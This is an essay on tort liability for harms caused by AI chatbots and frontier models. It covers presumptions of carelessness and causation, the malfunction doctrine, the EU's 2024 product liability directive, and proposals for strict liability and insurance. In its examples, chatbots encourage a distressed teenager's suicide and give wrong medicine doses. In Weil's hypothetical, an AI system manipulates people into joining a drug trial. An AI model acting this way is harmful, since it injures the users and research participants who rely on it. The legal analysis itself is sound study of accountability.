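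The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, illustrates the uses and limits of chat logs as evidence. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. If the transcripts show that the chatbot kept returning to the theme unprompted, an expert could rerun the sessions without stored memory to see whether it still did. If the boy raised the theme each time, the memory probably mattered less, and the family's lawyers would do better to focus on how the chatbot responded. Neither result would establish what the boy would have done after a different conversation.

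## Rules for cases in which the proof cannot be made

The dosage claimant may find that the company has deleted the version of the chatbot that injured her, or that the tests would cost more than her claim is worth. She can still win, because some rules allow a jury to infer a missing fact, others require the company to disprove it, and strict liability makes the company's care irrelevant.

American courts already use several such rules:

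| Rule | What it presumes | What she still has to show | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res ipsa loquitur | The defendant was careless | Carelessness usually causes this kind of accident, and the defendant is the likely source | Evidence of proper care or of another cause |
| Malfunction doctrine | The product was defective when sold | The product failed as defective products do, and nothing else fully explains the failure | Evidence of misuse, wear or alteration |
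| Heeding presumption | She would have followed an adequate warning | The warning was missing or inadequate | Evidence that she ignored similar warnings or already knew the danger |
| Causal-link rule | The carelessness caused the injury | The carelessness made this kind of injury more likely, and this kind of injury happened | Evidence that it would probably have happened anyway |

### Inferring carelessness or a defect from the accident

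In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upstairs window onto a man in the street. The man couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court let his claim go forward because barrels don't normally fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. Lawyers call inferring carelessness from the accident itself res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

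One version of res ipsa loquitur requires that the defendant had exclusive control over whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan finds this version of little use for AI, because control does not distinguish careless developers from careful ones. A newer version requires that such accidents ordinarily happen because people in the defendant's position are negligent. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, an article on robots and negligence, Casey (2020) argued that removing the human from the loop transforms responsibility but not necessarily liability.

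The malfunction doctrine is the equivalent in product law. If the steering of a new car fails on its first drive, the owner doesn't have to identify the faulty part or say whether the defect was in design or manufacture. Texas courts are less generous to owners, as the case of the Ford pickup with the broken axle shows. Software doesn't wear out, so an AI company can't blame a failure on age, but it can blame an unusual prompt or another firm that retrained the model.

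These inferences depend on the assumption that careful companies seldom have the same accident. Suppose careful companies handle 90% of conversations and careless companies handle the rest.

| Event | Careful companies, per million conversations | Careless companies, per million conversations | Share of events due to careless companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believable but wrong dose | 100 | 400 | 31% |
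| Encouragement of suicide | 0.1 | 10 | 92% |

A careless company is four times as likely as a careful one to give a wrong dose in any one conversation, but careful companies give most of the wrong doses because they handle far more conversations. A jury that inferred carelessness from a wrong dose alone would usually be mistaken. If careless companies handled half of all conversations, they would give 80% of the wrong doses, so the strength of the inference also depends on how many of the conversations careless companies handle. For encouragement of suicide, the inference is strong in both cases.

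### Presuming that care would have helped

Res ipsa loquitur helps a claimant prove carelessness, but she may also be unable to prove that care would have prevented her injury. Courts have often faced this problem in cases about missing warnings, because nobody can know for sure whether the injured person would have obeyed one. Under the heeding presumption, the company has to produce evidence that she wouldn't have. A chatbot's log may contain such evidence, for example if she had dismissed three earlier suggestions to ask a pharmacist. Not every state accepts the presumption, and a California appeals court declined to adopt it in *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Co.* (2010).

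A court could extend the same reasoning to a skipped safety test by presuming that the company would have acted on a bad result, just as it presumes that a user would have obeyed a warning. To rebut this presumption, the company would have to argue that it might have released a chatbot it knew to be dangerous.

*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) closely resembles the dosage case. A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the recommended maximum. She developed a rare lung disease and died. The government accepted that the prescription was negligent. Expert evidence linked the disease to the drug, but it was much harder to prove that she would not have developed it on the correct dose.

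Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that an overdose is careless because it makes harmful side effects more likely. If a careless act raises the chance of a certain kind of accident and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. The negligent party can then present evidence that the carelessness was not the cause.

The dosage claimant could use this rule if the company carelessly omitted the output filter. The omission made dangerous doses more likely, and she received one. But the filter stops only a quarter of dangerous answers, so it probably would not have stopped hers. Calabresi's rule suits cases in which nobody knows how much difference care would have made, and is harder to justify when someone has measured the difference and found it small. The company could rebut the inference with the filter's error rates if it had tested the filter.

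Other courts have gone further. Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain decided not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard. The man was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and nobody could show that a search would have found him alive. The appeals court still held the shipowner liable for full damages.

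In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. No one saw how it happened. California's highest court required the motel to disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could make a similar argument against an AI company that carelessly kept no logs, since evidence of what its model did would be missing because of the company's carelessness.

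Courts have even relaxed the requirement to identify the company that caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES couldn't tell which manufacturer had supplied it. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Victims of a cyberattack might ask for the same treatment if they can't tell which published model the attacker used. But the DES manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ greatly in what they can do and how readily they refuse requests. A developer's market share could therefore be a poor measure of its contribution to the harm.

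### A malfunction rule for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring a malfunction doctrine into negligence law. Clearly flawed behaviour by an AI model would satisfy the claimant's burden of production on breach. The jury could then find the developer careless without expert testimony or internal emails. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

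He reasons that egregious behaviour has two likely explanations, both of which suggest negligence. The developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could combine. Under the first, a model malfunctions if, while acting much like a person, it does something harmful that would have been seriously unlawful for a person, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people.

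A chatbot that urges a distressed teenager to kill himself easily meets both definitions. No parent expects this, and a person who did the same could face prosecution in many places. The family could therefore reach the jury on breach with little more than the transcript. The company could point to its test results and to the times the chatbot had told the boy to seek help. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to his death.

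A plausible but wrong diagnosis is a much harder case to resolve. Suppose a man having a heart attack tells the chatbot that his chest has hurt since dinner, and it replies that he probably has heartburn. A doctor who made this mistake would not have committed a crime or an intentional tort, so the first definition doesn't apply.

If a malfunction is defined by what users may expect, the result depends on how that expectation is worded. If users may expect a correct diagnosis, every error is a malfunction, and the rule comes close to strict liability for medical advice. If they may expect a chatbot to tell anyone with chest pain to seek urgent help, failing to do so is a malfunction, but missing a rare disease is not. The narrower wording seems better because jurors could recognise the failure from the transcript without knowing how the illness turned out. Under that wording, recommending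 a tenfold overdose of a common painkiller would be a malfunction, while bad advice about an obscure drug interaction probably would not.

Even a response that encourages suicide can be ambiguous, because the user may have asked for a scene in a novel. The court would need to see the whole conversation, including any signs that the user was really describing himself.

The stronger version, which puts the burden of persuasion on the company, would partly correct the incentive not to test. The company would have to show that it was careful, and it would have no evidence of this if it had never tested its model.

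One objection is that claimants who no longer need to prove carelessness will stop looking for it, so the public will learn less about what AI companies do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation for everyone else's benefit. He also expects claimants to keep investigating, because proof of bad conduct can bring punitive damages, and he notes that families in the first chatbot lawsuits already allege rushed testing. But those families sued under the existing rules, which require them to prove breach, so their complaints are weak evidence of how hard claimants would investigate without that requirement.

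### The European Union's new presumptions

The European Union has legislated rules of this kind. It adopted its product liability rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A paper by Michael Celone and colleagues, abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), notes that the directive expressly classifies software as a product, which American courts still dispute.

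A claimant must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. She doesn't have to prove carelessness or a reasonable alternative design, because the directive keeps the old test, which is the safety people are entitled to expect, and adds the safety required by law. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the material in an understandable form.

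Article 10 then lists the presumptions:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
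| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely |

The last presumption concerns inscrutable systems most directly. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and also mentions a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to explain which characteristics of the system make it so.

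The claimant still has to show that the defect or the causal link is "likely", and how much the rule helps her depends on the country's usual standard of proof. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts likelihood makes a big difference there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule would help an Irish claimant only if "likely" means something less than that.

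The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can restrict this defence. The dosage company could hardly use it, since a few thousand test questions would probably have exposed the errors. A developer would have had a much better argument before anyone had discovered emergent misalignment.

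European law may also make it difficult to bring claims over inaccurate advice. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The dosage company would surely cite this case, and the new preamble confirms that information is not itself a product. The claimant could answer that she is suing over software that generates doses, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. Her answer seems persuasive, but the court has not yet decided such a case.

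A directive requires member states to change their own laws, in this case by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but she can ask a national court to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state. Products released before the deadline, such as a chatbot from 2025, fall under the old rules, but a substantial modification through an update can count as putting a new product on the market. The parties may therefore dispute whether an update like OpenAI's sycophantic one was substantial.

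BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products* lists the revised law among the European consumer organisation's success stories. Celone and colleagues worry that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating incidents. According to Legal Theory Blog, they add that this leaves boards without the information they need to supervise safety. Article 9 only partly remedies this, because it covers evidence the company already has. A court could order the company to compile figures from its logs, but probably couldn't order it to run a new experiment.

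### A withdrawn directive and California's bar

The product directive doesn't cover ordinary negligence claims. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under the proposal, a court would in some circumstances have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would have had to prove the fault and show that it had probably influenced the output and that the output had caused her damage.

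This would have dealt with the hardest step for someone who can prove that a company skipped a safety measure but can't trace the effect through the model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants who allege fault therefore still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

California has taken a much smaller step. AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy, but it presumes nothing in the claimant's favour. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. The dosage company couldn't argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it could argue that the filter would have missed this answer.

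### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability would go further than any presumption. American law already imposes it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when people are careful. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay if a stone hits a passer-by, however careful the blasting was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

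He argues that even best practice may leave an AI system dangerous, and that the company knows more about its systems than any regulator. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge and to hold a model back when the expected harm exceeds the expected earnings. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to companies that hope for vast revenues.

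Ordinary damages can't cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that can't honestly recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court could award ordinary damages for those injuries and punitive damages for the larger risk the episode revealed.

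Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in one case. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge developers for a $10 trillion disaster by collecting $10 billion in each near-miss case, but with 10 near misses they could collect only $100 billion. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are rare. It also requires courts to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a model that is hard to understand also makes the damages hard to calculate.

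Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed a different scheme for highly automated vehicles, called manufacturer enterprise responsibility. Manufacturers would pay into a fund that compensates people for crash injuries regardless of fault. *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars* compares the fund to workers' compensation, but argues that courts should try applying product liability before legislators replace it.

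A fund works well when everyone can recognise the event that triggers payment. If a driverless car hits a wall, its passenger's broken arm plainly arose from the car's operation. It is much less clear which suicides, divorces or missed diagnoses arise from a chatbot's operation.

Legislators are considering narrower measures. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable to people other than the user if a model did something that would be negligent or intentionally wrongful if a person did it. Ramakrishnan lists several others, including the federal AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. A Michigan bill would let minors sue over harm from companion chatbots, and a Florida bill would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation. A fixed sum could help a family that can prove a company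 broke a rule but not what the violation did to their child.

### Lost benefits and the case for subsidies

Under strict liability, a company may withdraw a useful service because it pays for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit. Even with the fine-tuning and the filter, the dosage chatbot would cause about 38 cents of harm per conversation. Suppose the company earns 10 cents per conversation and each answer is worth $10 to the user. The company would lose 28 cents per conversation and might stop answering questions about medicines, although the answers do far more good than harm. Under negligence law, a careful company would not owe the 38 cents.

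Weil answers that customers can pay higher prices if the product is worth it. That works if most of the benefit goes to the people who would pay, but less well if it goes to others, such as a patient's relatives or a hospital that sees fewer emergencies. Ramakrishnan also rejects the idea that a product should leave the market if its revenue can't cover the damage it causes. He thinks liability has probably driven out vaccines that did far more good than harm.

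Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the model's answers. If the dosage company received $5 million a year whatever it did, it would still lose 28 cents on every conversation about medicines. A payment of 30 cents for each such conversation would remove the loss, but officials would have to set a rate for every kind of answer a general-purpose model can give. They would need to distinguish a useful answer about doses from a harmful one, a judgement close to the one a jury makes in a negligence case.

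### Companies that could go bankrupt

Strict liability can also give a company too little reason to be careful when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. In Ramakrishnan's earlier example of three safety programmes against a $200 billion disaster, the developer can lose at most its $5 billion in assets. The expected loss in the table is $5 billion times the probability of disaster, which falls from 2% with no programme to 0.1% with the comprehensive one.

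| Programme | Cost | Expected loss of assets if liable | Total if liable | Total if a court would find it careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | – |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company minimises its costs by choosing the basic programme, for a total of $60 million. Under negligence law, it chooses the advanced programme if it expects a court to accept that programme as reasonable care, because it can then avoid liability by spending $50 million.

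Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes. But if the court demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and on these figures it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A standard has no effect on a company that thinks only of money if the cost of meeting it is too far above what the company can lose.

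Compulsory insurance could help under either rule, because the insurer would have to pay damages that exceed the company's assets and would charge less for a safer model. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes requiring such insurance and putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. But insurers would need a way to estimate the risk, and they couldn't cover the largest disasters.

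### Less evidence of fault, and obstacles in existing law

A negligence trial makes a company's decisions public, and Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. If a claimant can win without proving fault, she has less reason to demand the company's emails. Publishing a model's weights also makes attacks harder to trace to the company, and juries would no longer decide whether doing so was careless.

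Courts would have trouble fitting AI into the existing category of abnormally dangerous activities. They have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them. The current Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and powerful models are becoming more common.

A legislature could ignore both limits, but it would still have to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify. A model that finds flaws in complicated software is a less obvious case, as is one that finds them only in simple software. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible line would depend on how much harm each capability is likely to cause and how good the reasons are for releasing it, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

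He is still open to a narrow form of strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. Because such malfunctions usually indicate carelessness, the rule would seldom make a careful company liable.

Abraham and Sharkey want different rules for different AI harms. They think courts can handle most black-box problems with familiar standards, such as whether the defendant acted reasonably or the design was defective, because these don't depend on an AI system's state of mind. They see choosing between uniform and diverse rules as the greater challenge, since tort law has moved towards a single standard of care over centuries. A fund might suit car crashes, a malfunction rule might suit chatbots that encourage suicide, and ordinary negligence might suit a debatable diagnosis. However, lawyers would then dispute which rule applies to a system that does several of these things.

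### Causation under strict liability

Under strict liability, the dosage claimant would not have to prove that the company was careless, or show what a missed test or missing filter would have done. She would only have to show that the dangerous answer caused her injury. On the earlier figures, her claim over the skipped test narrowly failed because the probability of causation was 0.486. Strict liability would raise that probability to 0.9, because the only doubt left in the calculation is whether she would have found the same bad advice elsewhere.

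She would still need evidence that the answer came from this company's model, that she acted on it, and that the overdose, rather than her illness, injured her. Those facts are fairly easy to prove with a saved conversation and a blood test. They are much harder to prove if the chatbot's influence was gradual or if someone else made the final decision.

If using a chatbot raised the suicide rate among distressed people only from 8 to 10 in 100,000, those rates would not establish that a particular user who died by suicide would probably have survived if he had not used it. Unless his family had better evidence, such as a conversation in which the chatbot talked him out of calling for help, they would lose their case without anyone having asked whether the developer was careful.

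Strict liability might even make causation harder to prove in such cases. Judges have often been lenient about causation because the defendant was clearly careless, as in the case of the captain who didn't search for his crewman. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability they would either keep judging carelessness without admitting it or examine causation more strictly. A family with weak evidence of causation might therefore want to prove that the company was careless even where the law no longer required it.
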